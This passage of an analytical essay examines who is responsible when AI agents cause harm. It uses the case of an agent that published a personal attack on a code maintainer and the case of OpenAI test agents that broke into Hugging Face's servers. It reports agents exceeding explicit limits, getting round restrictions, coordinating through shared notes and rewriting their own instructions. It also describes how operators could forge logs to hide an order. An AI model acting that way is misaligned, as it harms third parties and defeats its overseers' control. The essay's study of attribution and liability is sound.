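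Missing records can also be evidence. Rathbun's operator said they would delete the agent's machine. A person who had ordered the attack would want to do that, but so would an embarrassed person facing an angry crowd. The plan to delete it is therefore evidence of an order, but probably not strong evidence.

Comparing a detailed story with a vague alternative also distorts the ratio. The operator has given a full account of a neglected agent, but nobody has described a directed attack as fully. When a suspect says nothing, the regulator advises experts not to write that the findings are "consistent with" the prosecution's case, because they may fit another account equally well. A fair alternative in the Rathbun case would be specific, for example that the operator ordered the article in a short private message, watched the reaction for six days, then published an edited soul document and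 deleted the rest. That story predicts nearly all the public evidence as well as the operator's does.

### Staged evidence

An operator who wants an attack to look spontaneous can prepare evidence for that. Suppose that Rathbun's operator, not a vendor, had supplied the message log in the worked example. Let s be the chance that an operator who ordered the attack would edit the log before handing it over:

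P(clean log, if ordered) = s × P(clean log, if edited) + (1 − s) × P(clean log, if not edited)

Suppose an edited log looks clean 95% of the time and an unedited one 10% of the time. If nobody edits logs, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, as before. If one such operator in ten edits them, the probability of a clean log rises to 0.185 and the ratio falls to 4.9. If half of them do, the ratio is 1.7, and a clean log is hardly better evidence than a denial.

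Investigators of cyberattacks have long dealt with this problem. Malware named Olympic Destroyer struck the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and within days researchers had found features in it that they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The most persuasive clue was the Rich header, a hidden block of data in the program file that records which tools built it. SecurityWeek reports that the header exactly matched components used by Lazarus, a North Korean group, and matched nothing else in the files of the security company Kaspersky.

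*The Olympic False Flag* recounts how Kaspersky's researchers first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. They looked again because the motive and some of the methods they had seen at a compromised site in South Korea did not fit that group. When they checked the header by hand, it did not match the code it was attached to. Kaspersky concluded on its research site, Securelist, that somebody had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus sample, but that nobody could fully understand why.

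The researchers caught the forgery by comparing the clue with evidence that the forgers had not prepared. An investigator of an agent can similarly check a chat export against GitHub's timestamps and the model vendor's record of calls, neither of which the operator can edit. A forged soul document is harder to catch because there may be nothing to compare it with.

No one knows how often operators stage evidence. The Cipher Brief's *How Spy Agency Hackers Pose as Anybody* points out that observers don't recognise a successful false flag, so the known cases are mostly failures. In SC World's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*, Kevin Mandia, head of the security company Mandiant, suggests that states avoid framing one another because they don't want everybody doing it. An anonymous hobbyist has no diplomatic relations to protect, but also has less skill and less reason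 to stage evidence.

Genuine evidence can also fit more than one suspect. The Cipher Brief gives the example of an attack during Moscow business hours, from a Russian internet address, by someone with a Cyrillic keyboard. These details could fit the Russian government, independent Russian hackers, or people imitating them. Rathbun's steady hours also fit more than one explanation.

Rid and Buchanan (2014) say in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that investigators widely use working hours and language settings to support a theory, although both are easy to fake. They find mistakes more revealing. The founder of Silk Road, an online drugs market, gave himself away by reusing a username from an old post that included his real email address. A slip is better evidence than a careful statement because the person didn't mean to provide it. The operator's spelling mistakes are slips of this kind and can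 help show who typed a line, but so far nobody has found one that reveals an order.

The damage is also a poor guide to intent. Rid and Buchanan describe a cyberattack that causes a small power cut. The attack might be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident while someone was exploring the network. Similarly, Rathbun's operator may have wanted a sharp complaint and got a personal attack, or wanted something more harmful and got an article that mostly embarrassed the agent.

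### Starting odds and famous cases

Nobody knows the right starting odds for Rathbun. Suppose again that 10,000 agents each have one code change refused and that 10 of them publish an attack unprompted. The odds then depend on how many operators would order an attack, and both rates used here are guesses. If one operator in 2,000 would, there will be 5 ordered attacks, and the starting odds are 2 to 1 for an undirected attack. If one in 100 would, there will be 100 ordered attacks, and the starting odds are 10 to 1 for an ordered attack.

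The famous cases are a misleading sample because journalists are more likely to report an AI that attacks a stranger unprompted than a person who uses a chatbot to write insults. Suppose there are 10 unprompted attacks and 100 ordered ones, and journalists cover half of the unprompted attacks and one in twenty of the ordered ones. The public then hears of five of each and may conclude that half of such attacks are unprompted, when the true share is one in eleven.

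Shambaugh points out that this type of attack had not happened before. That is a weak argument about starting odds, because it counts against every explanation. The Hugging Face intrusion has since made it more plausible that agents can do serious harm nobody ordered. But those agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, so the case is little help in estimating how often a coding assistant attacks a volunteer.

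### How experts state their confidence

Experts disagree about whether to calculate a likelihood ratio without good data. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that practitioners should estimate the ratio from measurements, not personal probabilities, and report how precise the estimate is. The regulator accepts judgements based on experience if the expert identifies them as such and uses words instead of figures. Rid and Buchanan go further and argue that no routine can calculate or fully automate attribution. They warn that mathematical abstraction can hide a lack of insight.

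Every probability in the Rathbun case is a guess, so a final figure of 64% or 75% deserves little trust. The calculation is still useful for comparing pieces of evidence, because under any reasonable guesses a denial is weak evidence and a complete log held by a vendor is strong evidence.

Security companies often state their confidence in words. Sophos reserves "high confidence" for judgements with consistent reporting from several sources, few gaps, few assumptions and a low potential for deception, and adds that even these may be wrong. "Moderate confidence" means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks enough corroboration. By these definitions, the claim that nobody ordered the Rathbun article would probably not reach even moderate confidence, because its main source is anonymous. The claim that nobody at OpenAI ordered the Hugging Face attack has much better support,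 but it probably falls short of high confidence because OpenAI supplied most of the evidence.

Forensic experts also avoid ruling on intent, which the regulator treats as an element of the offence for a court to decide. Similarly, under the European guideline, as NIST summarises it, the expert assesses the value of the findings and does not give an opinion on the competing accounts. An expert on agents could tell a court that a log is about nine times more probable if there was no order than if there was one, and leave the court to weigh this with the other evidence.

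### A ranking of the evidence

The ranking below puts first the evidence that best separates the explanations and is hardest for an operator to fake. The order is a judgement, and it assumes the evidence is available.

| Evidence | Order or no order? | Careless configuration or drift? | How easily could the operator fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor's log of the run | Very good | Fair: contains the files as loaded, but not who wrote them | Hard, though an order given elsewhere may be missing |
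| Dated versions of the configuration, lodged with an outsider | Good for standing orders, poor for messages | Very good: shows when each line appeared | Hard afterwards, but the agent may have run on other files |
| Records of warnings and of the operator's responses | Fair | Very good: shows what the operator could foresee | Hard in a company with many staff, easy for one person |
| Reasoning the agent wrote during the run | Good | Poor: the persona's influence may not appear | Easy if only the operator has a copy |
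| Operator's own export of messages | Good if complete | Fair | Easy unless the chat service confirms it |
| Repeat runs of the configuration | Poor | Good: shows whether the harm was likely | Hard to fake the runs, easy to supply a different file |
| Undated configuration file | Poor | Poor | Easy |
| Public activity record | Very poor: mainly shows that an agent was at work | Very poor | Hard to alter, easy to stage with a timer |
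| Operator's statement | Very poor | Poor | Very easy |
| Agent's apology or later explanation | Very poor | Very poor | Very easy |

A vendor's log ranks first because it covers both messages and files and someone other than the operator holds it. For an operator who very probably did not order the harm, such as OpenAI, the second and third rows would matter more. An operator's statement can rank higher if it includes an admission that hurts the operator's own interests and that others can check.

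The ranking may not last, because attackers can adapt to what investigators check. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that, as far as his team knew, nobody had used the Rich header to identify attackers before Olympic Destroyer. The forgers had predicted that someone would look there, and counted on the forgery being hard to prove. If investigators come to rely on dated configuration files, an operator planning an attack can start filing harmless ones months ahead.

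## When responsibility depends on intent

A court has to determine what an operator intended only when the outcome depends on it, as criminal convictions and punitive damages usually do. GitHub could suspend an agent's account, and a judge could order its operator to take an article down, without knowing whether anyone had told the agent to write it. Whether compensation depends on intent varies, because laws differ in how much fault they require.

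### One harm under four standards

The law grades fault by what a person wanted, knew or should have known. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law, has four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Civil law uses similar grades and adds strict liability, which holds a defendant liable without fault. The table applies these standards to an agent's published attack on a named person and combines purpose and knowledge as intention.

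| Standard | What it asks about the operator | Ordered | Carelessly configured | Drifted despite ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did they want the harm, or know it was practically certain? | Yes | No | No |
| Recklessness | Did they see a serious risk and take it without good reason? | Yes | Only if they saw the risk | No |
| Negligence | Would a reasonable person have seen the risk and guarded against it? | Yes | Yes | No, unless they learned of the harm and let it continue |
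| Strict liability | Did something they are answerable for cause the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An operator who ordered the attack meets every standard, but proof of an order matters mainly for the first two rows. Public argument about MJ Rathbun has focused on whether there was such an order, although a victim who wants compensation often has to show only negligence. In that case, it matters more whether the operator was careless or the agent drifted despite ordinary care.

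*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that people intend the means they choose as well as their ends. An operator who ordered a humiliating article only to get some code merged would therefore have intended the humiliation. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an operator whose agent chose the means by itself.

Recklessness depends on which risks the operator was aware of. Rathbun's operator admits expecting a nuisance for maintainers, which is a different risk from an attack on one of them by name. If the agent reported Shambaugh's refusal that night and the operator left the response up to it, the case for recklessness would be stronger, but still open to dispute.

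Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) describes an American doctrine of "collective knowledge", under which a court can add up what separate employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. In May, one OpenAI team saw agents leaving notes for each other, and in June other staff saw the message board. Together they knew more than any one of them did, but none of it was about an attack on an outside company. Not all courts accept the doctrine, and it is a poor substitute for intent. The US computer-crime statute punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", and on the evidence so far nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

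For negligence, American courts often start from a formula by the judge Learned Hand, which Mukherjee and Chang also use. A person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the loss. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's posts is an attack, each attack costs its victim $20,000, and reading a post before it goes up takes $5 of the operator's time. P × L is then $20, so an operator who doesn't read the posts is negligent. At one attack in 100,000 posts, P × L is 20 cents, and reading them all would be excessive. The two sides are equal at one attack in 4,000 posts. By the rule used earlier for clean test runs, an operator would need about 12,000 harmless posts in a row to show that the true rate was below one in 4,000.

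These figures are invented, and a court would ask what a reasonable person could have estimated in February 2026, when nobody had measured the rate. The formula does show that "nobody ordered it" is only a partial defence, because an operator who gave no order may still have skipped a cheap precaution.

Moral blame doesn't follow the table exactly. If 1,000 people run the same careless set-up and one agent attacks somebody, all 1,000 were equally careless, but only one will face a civil claim. Philosophers call this moral luck. Someone who thinks blame should depend on people's choices will judge the other 999 just as harshly.

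Defamation law adds a complication for Shambaugh because its tests of fault mostly concern the truth of the claims, not the wish to hurt. In the United States, a private person suing over a matter of public concern generally has to show at least negligence about the truth. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the claims were false or seriously doubted them. If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, an operator who had never read the article could reply that they had no doubts about it, and so could one who had ordered it without checking the facts.

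### The responsibility gap

In the last column of the table, no test of fault is met, so someone has been harmed and nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that, with ordinary machines, people blame the operator when the machine works as specified and the manufacturer when it doesn't. Matthias argued that this way of assigning blame fails for machines that keep learning, because the manufacturer or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted by Mukherjee and Chang).

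When lightning strikes a house, no one is at fault, and the law usually leaves the loss with the homeowner. An AI agent is different because someone chose to run it and expected to gain from it. Leibo and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, worry that agents' owners will keep the benefits while outsiders bear the risk, since an owner can say they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

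A gap in responsibility can also shift blame onto whichever human is nearest. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang use the case to show how criminal law depends on finding a person with a guilty mind. The driver was not just a scapegoat, since federal investigators found that her distraction was the probable cause, but her conviction did not resolve any questions about how Uber had designed the car.

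Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, denies that any existing system creates a gap in responsibility. Somebody always chooses what a model is trained to achieve, and others choose its training data, the setting in which it runs, its prompts and how closely to monitor it. Hilbert treats these as five layers of human intention, each with its own share of responsibility. The link to human intention would break only if a system could replace its objectives with ones not derived from any human input, which he says no current system can do.

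Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The manufacturer of a fair die chooses the odds but not which number comes up. If five identical rolls in a row cause damage, the manufacturer could have calculated the risk and printed a warning. Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01%, which is right for one particular number, but for any number it is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. Responsibility therefore depends on the choice of odds rather than the individual result, and the law can grade it by what each party knew or should have known.

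His most disputable claim is that when an agent does something unexpected in pursuit of a goal a human gave it, this "deepens" responsibility for setting the goal. He gives the Hugging Face intrusion as an example. Elsewhere he says that unforeseeable behaviour weakens responsibility, which is also the ordinary legal view. The two statements are consistent if "deepens" refers to a duty to take precautions. Once people know that agents find harmful routes to harmless goals, anyone who sets such a goal has more reason to limit how the agent pursues it and to monitor the agent. That duty would have been light for a hobbyist in February 2026 and heavier for OpenAI in July, after its own staff had seen agents getting round their restrictions.

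Hilbert also simplifies the intrusion when he says that OpenAI tasked a model only with scoring well and that the model concluded that hacking another company was the fastest way. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the intended flaw, and the outside investigators found that the agents could have passed with flags they already had. OpenAI did set the goal, but the agents broke an explicit limit on how to pursue it. That makes OpenAI's choice of goal look less blameworthy and its failure to enforce the limit look more blameworthy.

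Rathbun's case tests the claim that the chain never breaks, because the agent could rewrite its own soul document. By Hilbert's standard the chain still holds, because the edits grew out of OpenClaw's default file, the operator's additions and whatever other people's agents had written on Moltbook. But because it leads to all of them, it doesn't identify who was at fault. Hilbert's last layer, which covers what people do after they learn of a problem, is more useful. He compares it to the duty of parents who have learned that their child is bullying others online. Whoever wrote the soul document, the operator apparently knew about the article soon after it appeared, and left the article up and the agent running.

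### Inferring fault from the system itself

Mukherjee and Chang accept that an agent's independence can hide what the humans around it intended, and they propose to look through the agent to those humans. They call the method Operational Agency and describe it as a legal fiction, because the court examines the agent as if it had a state of mind while holding only people responsible. It has three parts:

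- The agent's built-in goals stand in for intent. A system whose reward function pays it to get round copyright protection is direct evidence that its maker wanted infringement. A goal such as "maximise engagement at all costs" points to recklessness or negligence.
- Its ability to predict outcomes stands in for foresight. If its own logs contained a warning, the developer can't claim that nobody could have known.
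- Its safeguards stand in for the standard of care, tested by Hand's formula and by whether a safer design was available.

A second tool, a graph of who and what influenced each step, then divides responsibility among developers, deployers and users. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user never asked for copying, and nobody can sue the agents.

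The method works better for OpenAI than for Rathbun's operator. OpenAI trained the models, designed the test and held the logs. Many of its agents had written that the attack was outside their task. Under the second part of the method, those remarks could be evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen, even though nobody had read them at the time. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1932 case in which a court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm. They consider a developer who ignores warnings it already has to be in a worse position than those owners.

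A hobbyist has no reward function or training data for a court to inspect, only a soul document, which is consistent with more than one intent. The first part of the method, inferring the operator's intent from the agent's conduct, is also weak when the agent has drifted, because its apparent goal is no longer the one its operator gave it. A court relying on this inference would treat every drifted agent as an obedient one. Inspecting the safeguards is safer because it shows what the operator left out, regardless of what they intended. Rathbun, for example, apparently needed nobody's approval before it published.

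### Agents that other agents have shaped

An agent may also have picked up its behaviour from many others. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there may be "no traceable causal connection" between an agent's decision and any particular human. Different people own the parts, and the effective design changes with each request. An investigator would have to freeze the system to find out who shaped a given act.

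The objection has little force in the Hugging Face intrusion. Some agents took assignments from others, but OpenAI ran them all, so its responsibility doesn't depend on which agent started the plan. The objection is much stronger for an agent that has spent weeks on Moltbook. Thousands of owners could each have slightly influenced its behaviour, even if none of them had heard of matplotlib.

Still, this only shows that nobody can trace the cause to one person. Burgess himself holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it and thinks that negligent operating policies could be a basis for blame. Someone who lets an agent read strangers' posts, save anything from them and publish without review has accepted the risk of harm, even if no one can tell which post caused it. A court can ask whether that choice was careless without reconstructing the agent's history.

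Some responses to the responsibility gap don't depend on finding a culprit. Leibo and colleagues propose letting courts act against the agent itself when they can't find an owner. Maritime law already lets courts seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden. Leibo and colleagues also draw on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave for doing business and that limited the master's liability. An agent could similarly be required to hold a deposit or insurance before trading. A deposit would have paid Shambaugh something without anyone knowing who ran Rathbun. Seizing the agent would have achieved less, because it owned nothing of note and its operator soon deleted it. Leibo and colleagues concede that an agent can copy itself under a new identity to escape a penalty.

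Hilbert points to pooled funds. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose pays compensation for injuries, and about 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A small levy on model use could work the same way, but it would give a careless operator no reason to be more careful.

### What two new laws do

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), approved on 13 October 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC, so it was in force during both of the 2026 cases.

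The bill was preventive, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). The committee's example of a failed attempt was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The chatbot had given a bereaved passenger wrong advice about a discount, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

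Business groups feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about how an AI had behaved. The final text allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Rathbun's operator could not defend a claim in California by saying "the agent did it, not me", but they could say that no reasonable person would have expected it to. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case. The law stops a defendant from using the last column of the table as a complete answer, but the parties can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned in its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that courts may struggle to decide foreseeability when a system behaves unpredictably.

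The law also requires a defendant. An American plaintiff can often sue an unnamed person and ask the court to make a platform reveal who that person is, but AB 316 adds nothing to that procedure.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) takes a different approach. It revises the rules on defective products, which don't require fault, and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it comes too late for either case. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

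- If the claim is plausible, the court can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software still under its control. Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning. A company that sells agents therefore could not easily escape liability by arguing that an agent's behaviour drifted after the sale.

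The directive would have helped Shambaugh very little, even if it had applied in time. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but not damage to reputation. It also excludes free software developed outside any commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed under it, since only natural persons can.

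When the responsible company is unknown, the directive helps victims more than California's law does. A victim can ask a distributor to name the manufacturer or the distributor's own supplier, and a distributor who fails to do so within a month becomes liable. Some online marketplaces have the same duty. But these rules apply to companies that make and sell products, not to a hobbyist who downloads free software and runs an agent at home. They would help a victim find the seller of a defective agent, but not an anonymous person who had misused a sound one.

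### Whether the answer matters

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh wrote that whether somebody had ordered the article "matters less than many are thinking". If somebody had, anyone could now harass a stranger easily and without being traced. If nobody had, software already in circulation would attack a person who stood in its way. He thought both possibilities were bad and asked which was worse. He called for a policy that makes operators liable and agents traceable, which doesn't depend on which possibility was true.

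He is right about much of the harm, and under strict liability his claim for compensation would also be the same either way.

But in the same post he explains why he was a "uniquely well-prepared first target". He had already identified the author as an AI agent, so he knew the article did not come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically. A victim who learned that a person had ordered the attack would lose that reassurance and might need a lock on the door, a police report or a court order against that person. So the answer also matters to victims, because it affects what they have to fear.

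Intent matters most for criminal guilt, since the crimes that would fit an attack by an AI agent, such as harassment, generally require a guilty state of mind. Strict liability can justify making somebody pay for the harm, but most people would think it unjust to imprison an operator for something they neither wanted nor could have foreseen.

The answer also affects what needs fixing. If someone ordered the attack, the useful steps are to stop that person and to find out why the model complied. If the set-up was careless, OpenClaw could restore a default rule that makes agents ask before they publish, and warn users about popular prompts that remove it. If the agent drifted despite ordinary care, punishing the operator would teach other operators little, and the fix is up to the model vendors and the people who write the agent software. However, new safeguards on every agent won't stop a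 harasser who can switch them off.

Some precautions can be taken before anyone knows why an agent caused harm. Requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes anything about a named individual would reduce attacks caused by carelessness or drift. It would not stop attacks the operator ordered, because the operator would approve them.

### The incentive to say that the agent did it

If the law treats harm that an agent drifted into more leniently than harm its operator ordered, every operator who ordered harm has a reason to claim drift. That claim is easy to make and hard to disprove when only the operator has the records. Leniency can also give honest operators a reason not to check what their agents do, since an operator who never reads an agent's drafts can truthfully say that they didn't know.

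Rathbun itself published a version of this defence. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent objected to the claim that "the operator is responsible", because a human subordinate can be corrected or dismissed, while the agent could only work within the parameters it was given. It asked what an operator could do to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. The operator could have taken away its accounts or shut it down, as they later did. The agent added that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, which is backwards. Its point about parameters also counts against the operator, who had set many of them.

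California's law removes the simplest form of the excuse that an AI agent "did it by itself", but an operator can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Under strict liability, neither argument would defeat a claim for compensation. But careful operators would then have to pay as well as careless ones, and operators who could no longer use the excuse would have more reason to stay anonymous.

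A duty to keep logs is a narrower remedy. Operators would have to record their messages and their agents' actions, and a civil court could presume carelessness if the record was missing. Careful operators would want to keep good logs for their own defence. The EU directive contains part of this idea, but it requires defendants to disclose only the evidence at their disposal. A defendant who never kept a log has nothing to disclose, so the presumption may not apply unless another law requires the log.

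This would work less well against an operator who had ordered an attack. Their log would prove intent, and destroying it would lead only to a finding of carelessness, so they would destroy it. The victim would receive compensation, but the order would stay hidden. A criminal court could not presume intent from the missing log, since the prosecution has to prove it. Legislators could make destroying the log a serious offence, but that would help only against people the police could find.

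Logs held by the model vendor avoid this problem, because the operator can't delete them. Requiring vendors to keep them for a fixed period would also spare hobbyists most of the paperwork. But every customer would lose some privacy, and an operator who wanted no record could run an open model at home. If logs of ignored warnings count against a company, as Mukherjee and Chang propose, companies will be tempted to record less unless the law also sets a minimum they must keep.
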